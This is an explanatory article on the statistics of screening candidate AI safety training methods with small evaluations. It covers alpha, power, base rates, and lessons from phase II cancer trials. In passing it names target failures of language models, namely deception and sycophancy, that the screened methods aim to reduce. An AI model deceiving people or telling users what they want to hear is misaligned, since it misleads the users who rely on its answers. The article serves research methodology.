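# Setting error rates when screening alignment and safety training methods with small evaluations

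## What a screen decides and the two ways it can be wrong

A large language model first learns from a large body of text, and its developers then train it further to change how it behaves. Part of this later training is for safety and alignment, and is meant to make the model refuse to help with an attack, say so when it does not know something, or stick to the truth when a user would rather hear otherwise. A team can attempt this in many ways, by changing the training examples, the objective (the quantity that training pushes up or down), or settings such as the number of training steps. Each combination is a *candidate method* that might make a model safer or better aligned.

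Most teams have more candidate methods than they can test properly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that alignment research has many promising directions but too few people to pursue them. They therefore built AI agents that propose and try methods by themselves, and agents like these produce hundreds of candidates. Teams usually handle the excess with a *screen*, a small first test used to decide which candidates to test further and which to drop.

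In a simple screen, the team briefly trains a small model with the candidate method. It then gives the trained model a few hundred prompts written to elicit the bad behaviour, and a grader (often a second language model) marks each answer as harmful or acceptable. The model's score is the share of harmful answers. The team compares this score with that of the *baseline*, the same model without the candidate method, and keeps the method if the score fell by enough.

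Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran something close to this on a large scale. Their AI agents worked on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and proposed 1,601 methods across all runs. In the main experiments, each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The target models had 2 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the systems people use every day. The safety benchmarks averaged around 200 examples each. A *capability gate* rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

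### The two errors and their names

Two hundred prompts are a small sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions, so another draw would have given a somewhat different score. Training adds more randomness, since the same recipe gives different models from different random starting points. Chance can therefore make a method that does nothing look good or a method that works look useless.

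A *false positive* is a useless method that passes the screen. A *false negative* is a useful method that the screen drops.

Most of the safety literature uses "false positive" and "false negative" in a different sense. In a test for harmful behaviour, a positive result is a detected harm, and a false negative is a harm that the test missed. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) counts as false negatives the 3 of 366 harmful responses that an automated judge labelled safe. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer, also uses the term for harms that an automatic evaluator missed. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses it for deploying a model that is in fact unsafe. A screen tests a method, so "positive" means that the method passed. If a team wrongly believes a model is safe because a useless training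 method passed its screen, the same mistake is a false negative in Kaur's sense and a false positive for the screen. From here on, both terms refer to methods.

To attach numbers to the errors, the team first has to say what counts as useful. The *smallest effect worth finding* is the smallest true improvement that would justify keeping a method, and the team fixes it before testing anything. A *useful method* is one whose true benefit is at least that large. Three further quantities then describe the test:

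- *Alpha* is the chance that a method with no effect passes. Statistics textbooks call this the Type I error rate.
- *Beta* is the chance that a useful method fails, the Type II error rate.
- *Power* is 1 minus beta, the chance that a useful method passes.

Cancer researchers have long set up their small trials this way. Kramar, Potvin and Hill (1996), in *Multistage designs for phase II clinical trials*, describe the phase II trial, which typically has fewer than 50 patients, as a screen used to decide whether a drug goes on to a large trial. The designers choose two response rates in advance. For example, they might decide that a drug is not effective enough if 10% of patients or fewer would respond, and that it deserves a large trial if 30% or more would. Alpha is then the chance of passing a drug at the lower rate and beta is the chance of rejecting one at the upper rate, so neither applies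 to a drug at 20%. In practice, though, of 83 phase II reports that Kramar and colleagues collected from 1995 journals, 73 gave neither the two response rates nor the two error rates.

The last quantity, the *base rate*, is the share of candidate methods that are useful, and it doesn't depend on the test. Teams don't observe it directly, but they can make a rough guess from how their earlier candidates performed in thorough tests.

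### Forty candidates, eight of them useful

Suppose a team has 40 candidate methods and 8 of them are useful, so the base rate of useful methods is 20%. The baseline model gives harmful answers to 20% of the prompts. A useful method lowers that to 12%, a drop of 8 percentage points, which is also the smallest effect the team thinks worth finding. The other 32 methods have no effect. The team scores each model on a separate set of 200 prompts.

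How noisy is the comparison? The *standard error* is the typical size of the random error in a measured score or difference. For a score made of yes-or-no marks, Miller gives it as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of harmful answers and n the number of prompts. That comes to 2.8 points for the baseline and 2.3 points for a model trained with a useful method. When the two sets of prompts are independent, the squares of the errors add:

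√(0.2 × 0.8/200 + 0.12 × 0.88/200) = √0.001328 ≈ 0.036

So the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points, not far short of half the effect that the team is looking for.

To set a pass mark, the team starts with the conventional alpha of 0.05, though a screen can often use a looser one, and makes the test one-sided, so that only an improvement can count as a pass. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, recommend one-sided tests where the practical question is itself one-sided. The team's question is one-sided because it will drop a method that makes the model worse just as it drops one that changes nothing. Under the normal curve, random error exceeds 1.645 standard errors in a given direction 5% of the time. The pass mark is therefore 1.645 × 3.6, or about 6.0 points, which is 12 fewer harmful answers out of 200.

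A useful method will show an improvement of 8 points on average. That is 2 points, or 0.55 of a standard error, above the pass mark, so under a normal distribution a useful method passes about 71% of the time (the power) and fails about 29% of the time (beta). Of the 8 useful methods, about 5.7 pass and 2.3 fail. Of the 32 useless ones, 5% pass, or about 1.6.

| | Passes the screen | Dropped | Total |
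|---|---|---|---|
| Useful method | 5.7 | 2.3 (false negatives) | 8 |
| Useless method | 1.6 (false positives) | 30.4 | 32 |
| Total | 7.3 | 32.7 | 40 |

These counts are averages over many imagined repetitions of the screen, and a single run can differ from them considerably by chance. If the 40 comparisons are independent, all eight useful methods pass only about 6% of the time, and at least one useless method passes about 81% of the time.

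The example makes two simplifications. First, it uses a standard error of 3.6 points for every comparison, but when a method is useless, both models are at 20% and the standard error is 4.0 points. A pass mark based on 4.0 would require a 6.6-point improvement, which would lower the screen's power to about 65%. Second, the example leaves out methods with middling benefits, which are common among real candidates. A method with a true benefit of 3 points would clear the 6-point mark about one time in five. Whether passing such a method is a bad outcome depends on what the team does with it afterwards.

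### How far to trust a pass or a drop

After the screen, the team has about seven methods and wants to know how many of them are useful, rather than how often a useless method passes in general. Reading down the table's columns gives the answer. Of the 7.3 methods that pass, 5.7 (78%) are useful. Of the 32.7 that the team drops, 2.3 (7%) are useful.

Alpha is the share of useless methods that pass, but the team wants to know the share of passing methods that are useless. Here the first is 5% and the second is 22%. Similarly, beta, the share of useful methods that are dropped, is 29%, but only 7% of the dropped methods were useful. Greenland and colleagues include both confusions in their list of 25 common misreadings of statistics, as the beliefs that 5% of significant findings are false positives and that with 90% power a nonsignificant result has a 10% chance of being wrong. *A Systematic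 Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices* uses the usual terms, positive predictive value for the share of passing methods that are useful (78%) and negative predictive value for the share of dropped methods that the team was right to drop (93%).

What connects the two directions is the base rate. If b is the base rate, the share of passing methods that are useful is

b(1 − β) / [b(1 − β) + (1 − b)α]

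and the share of dropped methods that were useful is

bβ / [bβ + (1 − b)(1 − α)].

Keep the test exactly as it is, with alpha at 5% and beta at 29%, and change only the pile of candidates:

| Useful methods among the 40 | Share of passing methods that are useful | Share of dropped methods that were useful |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (base rate 5%) | 43% | 2% |
| 8 (base rate 20%) | 78% | 7% |
| 20 (base rate 50%) | 93% | 23% |

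If few of a team's ideas work, most of the methods it shortlists will not work, and very few of those it rejects would have. If many of its ideas work, nearly everything on the shortlist will work, but so would nearly a quarter of the rejected methods.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made the first half of this argument famous. He wrote the base rate as odds, R, the number of true effects for each absent one, and showed that a positive finding is more likely true than false only if (1 − β)R is greater than α. In the standing example R is 8/32, or 0.25, and the condition holds comfortably. With 71% power it would fail once R dropped below about 0.07, which for 40 candidates means two useful methods or fewer. (Ioannidis also models bias in analysis and reporting, which lowers the share of true findings further. The counts above assume there is none.)

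Power matters here as well. *Power or Alpha?* (Bartoš and Maier, 2022) gives an example with the same base rate and alpha as the 40 candidates. One person in five can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first, and an examiner tests the whole population at an alpha of 5%. The test is so short that its power is only 19%, and 51% of the people who pass have no such ability. In the screen, 22% of the methods that pass are useless. The tea test does worse because it finds too few of the real tasters to outnumber the lucky guessers.

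### "No significant difference"

Greenland and colleagues warn that in a small study even a large effect may be "drowned in noise". A method can therefore miss the pass mark even if it works, but researchers who record that it had no significant effect can easily remember a month later that it had no effect.

Suppose a candidate shows a 4-point improvement, and the team drops it because that is below the 6.0 threshold. Four points is 1.1 standard errors from both zero and the 8 points the team hoped for, so a method with no effect would produce this result about as often as a method with the full 8-point effect. The test therefore leaves the candidate's chance of being useful at about 20%, where it was before.

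The share of useful methods in the discard pile as a whole is lower, at 7%, because most of the discarded methods measured well below 4 points. There are long-established tools for telling these cases apart. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends confidence intervals and equivalence tests to biologists who want to show that a meaningful effect is absent. An equivalence test checks whether the data are good enough to rule out an effect of a given size. Ruling out a benefit of 8 points at the same 5% level requires a measured improvement under 2.0 points, which is 6.0 points below 8. About 23 of the 40 candidates will fall in that range, and on average only 0.4 of them are useful. Another 9.6 candidates lie between 2.0 and 6.0 points, and 1.9 of those are useful, which is 20% again. The evaluation gives the team no information about whether the methods in this middle group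 are useful, and the group contains most of the useful methods that the screen loses.

Researchers often mistake a nonsignificant result for the absence of an effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles that mentioned a nonsignificant result, and estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles make this mistake. Only 4% to 8% raise the possibility that the effect exists and the study missed it. The first figure comes from a fairly strict count, which includes soft phrasings such as "the groups were similar". Both figures are for psychology, and nobody seems to have made the same count for machine learning. But *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of significance tests are widespread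 even among people with advanced statistical training, so there is little reason to expect machine learning researchers to avoid them.

The capability gate of Chen and colleagues has the same problem in reverse, because a method passes when the difference is not significant. The gate rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on a capability benchmark lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, that required a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions to the letter, scores fell for the best method for each of the ten alignment failures, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points, and all of these methods passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gate "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". Ten drops out of ten are also hard to attribute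 to chance, even though none was significant on its own. Greenland and colleagues give a similar example in which five studies, each with P = 0.10, combine to P = 0.01.

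## How screening differs from confirmatory testing

The screen of 40 candidates leaves the team with about seven methods. One or two of them probably do nothing, and the team can't tell which from the scores. The screen is still good enough for deciding what to test next. Before the team publishes a claim that a particular method reduces harmful answers, or uses the method to train a model for the public, it needs a *confirmatory test*, a larger test that it plans in advance and runs on fresh data.

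Screening and confirmatory tests differ in how the team sets them up and what it does with the result. They can otherwise look the same, since each compares a trained model with a baseline and ends in a pass or a fail.

| | Screen | Confirmatory test |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which candidates get more testing | Whether the team may claim the benefit or rely on it |
| Error to guard against most | Dropping a useful method | Accepting a useless method |
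| Changes to the design | Allowed between rounds, but not within one | None once the team has written the plan |
| Data | Prompts from earlier rounds are acceptable | Prompts that played no part in choosing or tuning the method |
| What a pass justifies | Further testing | A claim about the method, under the conditions of the test |

### Sensitivity first, specificity later

Most drugs that look good in animals fail in people, so many critics of animal research have called for larger samples and stricter designs. Kimmelman, Mogil and Dirnagl (2014), in *Distinguishing between Exploratory and Confirmatory Preclinical Research Will Improve Translation*, replied that animal studies serve two purposes. Exploratory studies search an almost unlimited range of targets, drugs and doses for a few that deserve more work. Confirmatory studies test whether one of those few is good enough to justify a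 trial in patients. Exploratory studies should favour *sensitivity*, the chance that a useful treatment passes, while confirmatory studies should favour *specificity*, the chance that a useless one fails. For a screen, sensitivity is the power and specificity is 1 minus alpha.

The order matters because a useless method that passes the screen still faces another test, whereas a useful method that the screen drops usually gets no second look. Suppose the team relaxes its alpha from 0.05 to 0.20. The pass mark falls from 6.0 points to 3.1 and power rises from 71% to 91%. About 7.3 of the 8 useful methods now pass, but so do 6.4 of the 32 useless ones, and nearly half of the shortlist is worthless. The team then puts every method on the shortlist through a confirmatory test with a one-sided alpha of 0.025 and 90% power:

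| Alpha of the screen | Methods that go on to the confirmatory test | Useful methods that pass both | Useless methods that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 13.7 | 6.6 | 0.16 |

The looser screen lets the team find about 1.5 additional useful methods, and useless ones remain rare at the end. But the team must run six more large tests, and the gain may or may not justify them.

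Kimmelman and colleagues also argue that when useful treatments are very rare, most candidates that pass will be false positives even if the studies are excellent. With 90% power and an alpha of 0.05, this happens when the base rate is below about 5%. A team can therefore run a screen well and still see most of its shortlist fail later.

A method that passes screening may pass a second test with a smaller benefit. Luck inflates some results from small samples, and these are more likely to pass, so their effects tend to shrink when tested again. Kimmelman and colleagues point out that this *winner's curse* can look like bias where there is none. Animal research shows the pattern. *Strengthening translational preclinical research through confirmatory multi-laboratory studies* (Rotter, Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 German projects set up to confirm earlier exploratory findings.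 It also cites a systematic assessment in which studies run across several laboratories often found smaller effects than single-laboratory studies, or none.

A screen allows less flexibility than exploratory research does. Kimmelman and colleagues let exploratory researchers choose sample sizes and the order of experiments as they go, partly because the measurements themselves may still be under development. A team inventing training methods needs the same freedom, but it can rewrite its recipes, prompts or grader only between rounds. The error rates in the example hold only if the team fixes the pass mark and the prompts before it sees any scores. If it lowers the mark from 6 points to 5 because a favourite method scored 5.5, alpha is no longer known.

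So a screen is exploratory in its purpose but has to be fairly rigid in its execution. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, apply the distinction to computational methods, including machine learning, and treat the two modes as ends of a continuum. They too put sensitivity first in exploration and specificity first in confirmation. (Their table is an adaptation of one by Dirnagl, so this is not really independent support.)

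### The phase II precedent

Cancer medicine has used this kind of intermediate test for more than sixty years. Rubinstein (2014), in *Phase II design*, describes a rule from 1961 under which doctors gave a new drug to 14 patients and abandoned it if no tumour shrank. If a drug shrinks tumours in at least 20% of patients, the chance of seeing at least one response among 14 is just over 95%. The rule therefore kept beta below 5% for such drugs but put no limit on alpha. Even a drug that shrinks tumours in only 5% of patients would produce at least one response among 14 about half the time.

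Later designs limited both the false-positive and false-negative rates, commonly to 0.10 each. According to Rubinstein, this is because a false negative can end the development of a useful drug, and most specialists consider that at least as serious as losing time and money on a failed phase III trial (the large trial that tests whether a drug works).

Many of these trials had no control group, and researchers compared the results with those of past patients. This comparison is misleading when standard treatment has improved. In one of Rubinstein's examples, the share of patients on standard treatment whose cancer has not progressed after four months rises from 50% to 55%. If the designers miss this change, their trial's real alpha is 0.26 rather than the 0.10 they intended.

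The *randomised phase II screening trial* solves the problem by randomly assigning patients to the new treatment or a control. This can require four times as many patients as a trial without a control group, so designers reduce the number by accepting a higher alpha than they would in a phase III trial. Alpha is usually 0.10, though Rubinstein would consider 0.20 in exceptional cases such as rare diseases. The tradeoff is that researchers should almost never treat a positive result as definitive. Rubinstein cites proposals that only a P-value below about 0.005 could make a phase III trial unnecessary.

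One example is *Daily irradiation versus irradiation at two- to three-day intervals in stereotactic radiotherapy* (Tomita, Ishiyama and colleagues, 2022), the protocol for a Japanese trial comparing two radiotherapy schedules for patients with one to five brain metastases. Both groups receive three doses, either on consecutive days or at intervals of two to three days. The researchers assumed that daily treatment would control the treated tumours for a year in 70% of patients and that spacing out the doses would raise this to 90%. With a two-sided alpha of 0.20 and 80% power, they needed 70 patients. They count P < 0.20 as positive but state that such a result is not conclusive without a phase III trial.

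The alpha is two-sided, so it covers chance differences in either direction. If the schedules are equally good, the spaced one has a 10% chance of appearing significantly better, which corresponds to an alpha of 0.10 in the one-sided terms of the 40-candidate example. By the standard formula, the same comparison at a two-sided 0.05 would need about 120 patients instead of 70. But even with the looser alpha, a trial this small can reliably detect only a very large effect. If spacing the doses raised control from 70% to 80%, the trial would detect the improvement only about 40% of the time.

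Many other trials do not follow the precedent. Haslam, Olivier and Prasad (2023), in *Design, power, and alpha levels in randomized phase II oncology trials*, reviewed 186 trials published between January 2021 and June 2022, with a median of 100 patients. After converting every alpha to a one-sided value, they found that only 63 trials used 0.10 or more, while 85 used either 0.05 or a value no higher than 0.025, and 34 did not report an alpha. Power was between 80% and 89% in 113 trials, at least 90% in 31 and below 80% in 10.

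These choices are more conservative than the theory would suggest. A trial with an alpha of 0.05 and 80% power has a beta of 0.20, four times its alpha, which is hard to reconcile with the view that false negatives are at least as serious as false positives. The designers may have had a good reason, such as a low base rate, for which Rubinstein also recommends an alpha of 0.05, or they may have used 0.05 because it is the convention.

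### What a pass allows the team to do

One concern is that an alpha of 0.20 lets people make claims on weak evidence. Haslam and colleagues raise a similar one. They found that about a third of the trials they reviewed used a one-sided alpha above 0.05, that very few justified it, and that regulators were approving many cancer drugs on phase II data.

This is alarming because of the approvals. If every drug that passes then has to succeed in a phase III trial, a loose alpha only leads to some extra phase III trials. In the 40-candidate example, a useless method has a 20% chance of passing the loose screen but only a 0.5% chance of passing both tests. Without a second test, its chance of being accepted stays at 20%. A screen with a loose alpha is defensible as long as a pass leads only to more testing.

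That condition sometimes fails. Haslam and colleagues give the example of olaratumab, a drug for soft tissue sarcoma. Its phase II trial met its main endpoint and showed a statistically significant improvement in survival, a secondary endpoint. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug based on this trial. The phase III trial was negative, and olaratumab came off the market.

SABR, a precise, high-dose radiotherapy, has a less clear-cut history in patients whose cancer has spread to only a few places. The protocol, *Stereotactic ablative radiotherapy for comprehensive treatment of oligometastatic tumors (SABR-COMET)*, listed deciding whether a phase III trial was worthwhile as one purpose of the trial. The researchers used a screening design with an alpha of 0.20, as ESTRO's *SART for the Comprehensive Treatment of Oligometastatic Cancers* (2020) records. Among 99 patients, median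 survival was 41 months with SABR and 28 months without it (P = 0.090). This result passed the trial's own threshold but would have missed the conventional 0.05.

The same research group, in *A Review of Ongoing Trials of Stereotactic Ablative Radiotherapy for Oligometastatic Cancers*, noted that doctors around the world were increasingly using SABR for such patients despite little prospective evidence. Later trials gave mixed results. According to *Stereotaktische ablative Radiotherapie bei oligometastatischer Erkrankung* (2026), the evidence is strongest for prostate cancer. In lung cancer, a negative trial contradicts earlier favourable ones, and in breast cancer, two negative trials preceded the first positive sign. The paper recommends offering SABR selectively. SABR's pass in the original trial was a good reason to run more trials, but a trial of 99 patients with a mixture of cancers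 could not show which cancers the treatment helps.

A stricter alpha probably wouldn't prevent overclaiming by itself, because researchers also overclaim when their trial fails. In the survey by Haslam and colleagues, 119 trials missed their main endpoint, and researchers still drew a positive conclusion from 46 of them. Clear plans for further testing seem to matter more. Researchers drew a positive conclusion from a missed or unclear endpoint in half of the trials with vague plans, compared with 24% of those with clear plans. This is only a correlation, and judging plans from a published article is somewhat subjective, but it suggests that a team should commit to the next test before it sees the results of the screen.

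New computational methods don't have to pass an equivalent of a phase III trial before people adopt them. Lange and colleagues examined 115 articles from two biostatistics journals and found none that described any part of its research as exploratory or confirmatory. In 106 of them, the authors evaluated a method they had proposed in the same article. Lange and colleagues regard nearly all such evaluations as exploratory, because the inventors know and like their own method and may have developed it on the same data they use to test it. They call the result of an unplanned test *pseudo-confirmatory* when researchers present the test as planned.

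A team might screen 20 variants of a safety training method at an alpha of 0.20 and write a paper about the best one. If all 20 are useless, there is still a 99% chance that at least one passes, and readers who hear only about that one can't account for the other 19. Deploying a method straight from the screen makes the same mistake, with more serious consequences. In the loose screen of 40 candidates, a method that passes has a 47% chance of being useless, so the developer could easily release a model with a safeguard that does nothing.

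### Where model training is different

Much of phase II practice exists because patients are scarce and trials are slow. Tomita and colleagues allowed three and a half years to enrol their 70 patients. *Clinical trial design for primary brain tumors* (Gómez-Puerto, Yaringaño and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example of a randomised screening trial that needs 158 patients, who would take 20 months to recruit at eight a month and 40 months at four. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' AI agents trained each method for about half an hour on one GPU.

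At that price, a team can repeat a borderline run. It can also score the baseline again alongside every candidate, which avoids the problem drug researchers have when they use past patients for comparison. Repeats are cheap only for small models and short training runs, and a confirmatory test on a large model can be expensive. But Lange and colleagues warn that rerunning an exploratory study with a different random seed does not make it confirmatory. The second run shows whether the first was lucky in training, but it uses the same prompts and grader, so any quirks in them remain.

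A team can also give the same 200 prompts to the baseline and to all 40 trained models, which usually makes the comparisons less noisy. Doctors can't compare treatments this way, because they can't return a patient's disease to its earlier state after the first treatment. But if the team keeps reusing the prompts and adjusts its methods in response to the results, the methods gradually become fitted to the prompts, and their scores improve more than their behaviour does. Lange and colleagues call this data leakage, and common practices in machine learning encourage it. They cite a survey of 103 papers from major conferences between 2016 and 2021, in which more than 65% used three datasets or fewer. A screen can tolerate some leakage if a later test on new prompts will expose it, but the confirmatory test can't, because no later test follows it.

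Finally, a team can revive a method that it dropped. Cancer researchers fear false negatives in large part because a drug may well never be tested again once a company stops developing it after phase II. A training recipe is a few files, so the team can try it again next month on a better model or with a better evaluation. As long as teams do retest dropped methods, a false negative is less final than in medicine, which somewhat weakens the case for copying medicine's loose alphas.

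Retesting dropped candidates also changes the error rates. Suppose the team uses the original alpha of 0.05, gives every dropped candidate up to two more tries, each with a new training run and new prompts for both models, and keeps any method that passes once. If the tries are independent, a useful method now has a 98% chance of passing, up from 71%, and a useless one has a 14% chance, up from 5%. This may be a sensible screen, but the team should report its alpha as 0.14.

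## What it costs to drop a useful method or keep a useless one

Relaxing the screen's alpha from 0.05 to 0.20 added about 1.6 useful methods and 4.8 useless ones to the shortlist. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The team can roughly estimate both harms, though false positives leave far more evidence than false negatives.

### What a false positive costs

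Most of the cost of keeping a useless method is usually the confirmatory test it goes on to fail. At a one-sided alpha of 0.025 and 90% power, the standard formula gives about 440 fresh prompts per model. Running the prompts costs little compared with training the method several times with different seeds, perhaps on a larger model, and paying people to write new prompts and check the grader's marks. If five training runs cost $1,000 in total for compute and staff spend three days on the test at $1,000 a day, one confirmatory test costs $4,000. A team that has already run a few such tests can use the costs in its own records.

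A useless method on the shortlist can also delay the useful ones. There is no delay if the team runs its confirmatory tests in parallel. If it runs one test a week in random order, a useless method comes before half of the useful ones on average and delays each of those by a week. With 5.7 useful methods on the shortlist, every false positive adds about 2.9 method-weeks of delay. Testing the highest scorers first reduces the delay, because useless methods tend to have lower scores.

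Wrongly dropping or keeping a method does little harm if the team has no plans to use it. Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, simulated a scientific community that ran 100 experiments, where 9% of the possible experiments could find a real effect. When researchers repeated every positive result before publishing it, they needed about ten more experiments than when they repeated only the results that interested their colleagues, but they discovered no more true and interesting effects. Likewise, a useless method that passes the screen does almost no harm as long as nobody relies on it.

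A useless method on the shortlist may also pass the confirmatory test. If the two tests err independently, the chance of this is 2.5%. The expected loss is that chance multiplied by the loss from relying on the method, which includes the harm done by a model whose safeguard does nothing and the work on alternatives that people don't do because the problem looks solved.

A false positive can go uncorrected for a long time. Lewandowsky and Oberauer cite evidence that publishing a failed replication does not seem to reduce how often people cite the original finding. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* models a community that repeatedly tests the same claim but publishes only some of its negative results. With an alpha of 0.05, 60% power and a demanding standard of proof, the community is still likely to accept a false claim as fact unless negative results are at least 20%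 as likely to be published as positive ones.

### What a false negative costs

When the team drops a useful method, it loses the difference in harmful answers between the model it ends up with and the model it would have had with that method. This loss is close to zero if another method on the shortlist gives the same 8-point reduction and using both gives no further reduction. If the two reductions add together, the loss may be nearly the full 8 points. The confirmatory test would have rejected the method 10% of the time anyway, so the team should count only 90% of the loss.

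When a team drops a useful method, it loses the benefit until someone retries the method and it passes. The team can estimate how long that will take from how often people retry dropped methods. If there is a 10% chance each month that someone retries the method, and each retry has 71% power, the average wait is 14 months. Methods also go out of date, which limits the loss. If this one would have been obsolete after a year, the team loses about 8 months of use on average.

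A published negative result can also influence other people. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed drug projects in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014 to see what companies did after a competitor abandoned a project. When the failed drug used the same technology, companies became 23% more likely to abandon their own project. When it was also for the same market, the rate more than doubled. Krieger estimates that if companies hadn't learned from competitors' failures, they would have run another 1,683 project-quarters of phase II trials, at a cost of more than two billion dollars.

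This reaction saves money if the failed drugs really didn't work. If some of them did, it can lead other companies to repeat the mistake. Suppose three other AI teams are each working on a similar method, and each has a 20% chance of dropping it anyway. A 23% increase in that chance would mean 0.14 more abandoned projects on average, and a doubling would mean 0.6 more. Drug companies are only a rough guide to AI teams, since their projects cost far more to continue.

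AI safety researchers do change course after negative results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether sparse autoencoders, which split a neural network's internal activity into features that people can understand, could help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used in training. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are much simpler classifiers. This result and parallel work led the team to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. There is no sign that the result was a false negative. In a later synthetic test with known features, reported in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), autoencoders recovered only 9% of the features. But a false negative could have redirected the team's work just as easily.

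### Why false negatives go unnoticed

The confirmatory tests will expose most of the team's false positives, which will fail them, but none of its 2.3 false negatives. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, describe the same asymmetry in medicine, where clinical development "exists to cull false positives but can do little about false negatives". They know of no attempt to measure how often a field's negative results are right. The large replication project they discuss selected influential papers, nearly all of which reported positive results. Research funders have the same problem, because a proposal that fails the initial screening never re-enters the process, whatever its quality, according to *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026).

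The team's records will also understate the benefit of the useful methods it drops. In the standing example, a useful method has a true benefit of 8 points, but those that the screen drops have an average measured benefit of only 3.7 points, because they failed through bad luck. Those that pass have an average measured benefit of 9.8 points. The confirmatory test will correct that overestimate, but the dropped methods are not tested again, so their low figure stays in the records.

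In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2020) analyses this pattern, which psychologists call the hot stove effect. Suppose an option's true average payoff is zero, and someone tries it twice, then ten more times if the results were good but only once more if they were bad. If the first two results averaged +1, the overall average should fall to about 0.17, close to the true value, but if they averaged −1, it should recover only to about −0.67. With a standard deviation of 1, 59% of people who follow this rule end up underestimating the option. Screening is a more extreme case because a method with a bad first result usually gets no further trials.

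A team that learns only from the mistakes it can see will therefore tend to make its screen too strict. Each failed confirmatory test is a reason to raise the pass mark, but the team gets no comparable evidence for lowering it. Better confirmatory testing can't solve this. *The Long Way From α-Error Control to Validity Proper* argues that false negatives are often the more serious problem in behavioural science, because researchers who fail to consider an alternative hypothesis can't make up for it by testing their favourite one more rigorously. Similarly, a larger test of the seven shortlisted methods gives the team no information about the other 33.

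False negatives show up when several groups screen the same candidates. Biologists did this by silencing human genes to find which ones the influenza virus needs, and their lists of confirmed genes overlapped surprisingly little. *Limited Agreement of Independent RNAi Screens for Virus-Required Host Genes* attributes the disagreement mainly to genes that the screens missed, rather than to false positives.

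### When a miss is cheap and when it is expensive

Kane and Kimmelman argue that a false negative may do little harm in a well-funded field such as lung cancer, because a competing laboratory will probably pursue the idea. In neglected diseases and childhood cancers, there may be no other laboratory to pursue it.

Dropping a useful method also matters less when another could replace it. Suppose the useful methods are interchangeable and the team needs only one. If the pool contains eight, the screen has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of dropping them all. That chance rises to 8% with two and 29% with one. AI agents that propose hundreds of methods probably produce many near-duplicates, which makes any single miss less harmful. They may also keep returning to the same ideas, unless someone gives them a log of every method that failed the screen.

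Losing a method does more harm when it is the only one of its kind, partly because of what it might have led to. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, linked drug candidates to molecularly similar drugs that came later. Novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire later successes, but they are also harder to evaluate. If the same is true of training methods, a small evaluation could be least reliable for the methods whose loss would do the most harm.

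Misses are also expensive when useful methods are rare, because the team has to search longer for a replacement. With base rate b, it must screen 1/[b(1 − β)] candidates on average to get one useful method onto the shortlist. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) gives the number of false positives that come with each true positive:

W = (1 − b)α / [b(1 − β)]

In the candidate gene literature, where researchers tested individual genes for links to a trait, the paper puts W at nearly 5 and the effort at roughly 100 studies per genuine discovery. For the screen, suppose that devising and screening one candidate costs $200, or 0.05 of a confirmatory test. The replacement needs its own confirmatory test, but so did the method that the team dropped, so the extra cost is only the screening and the W wasted tests:

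| Base rate | Candidates to screen | Useless methods to test (W) | Extra cost, in confirmatory tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

This loss matters only if the team can get more candidates of the same quality. A team with few useful candidates shouldn't necessarily loosen its screen, because a low base rate also means more false positives.

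### Worley's argument for preferring false negatives

So far the costs suggest that dropping a useful method is often the worse mistake. Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, a paper revised in 2019, argues the reverse. The subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above human level. The argument has five premises:

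1. Someone will eventually build AGI.
2. The outcome will be close to either total success or existential catastrophe, with little in between.
3. If researchers reject an alignment scheme that would have worked, safe AGI arrives later than it could have, which is a comparatively small loss.
4. If they accept a scheme that doesn't work, they may build unsafe AGI by accident, which is an astronomically large loss.
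5. Researchers can't easily reduce their overall rate of error, but they can trade one kind of error for the other.

Worley concludes that, all else equal, researchers should rather ignore a research programme that would have worked than pursue one that will unexpectedly fail.

The problem is the word "pursue", because Premise 4 is about building an AGI that relies on a scheme that doesn't work, and pursuing a research programme is a much smaller commitment. A method that passes a first screen gets another test. The argument is therefore a good reason to be strict when deciding whether to rely on a method, but it gives little reason to make the first screen strict.

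If the loss from keeping a useless method is astronomical, even a 2.5% chance that one passes the confirmatory test may be too high. The team would give up less by tightening the confirmatory test than by tightening the screen. Suppose it uses the loose screen and wants to halve the number of useless methods that pass both tests. It could lower the screen's alpha from 0.20 to 0.10, but would then lose about 0.7 useful methods. Or it could halve the confirmatory test's alpha and keep the same power by using 18% more prompts.

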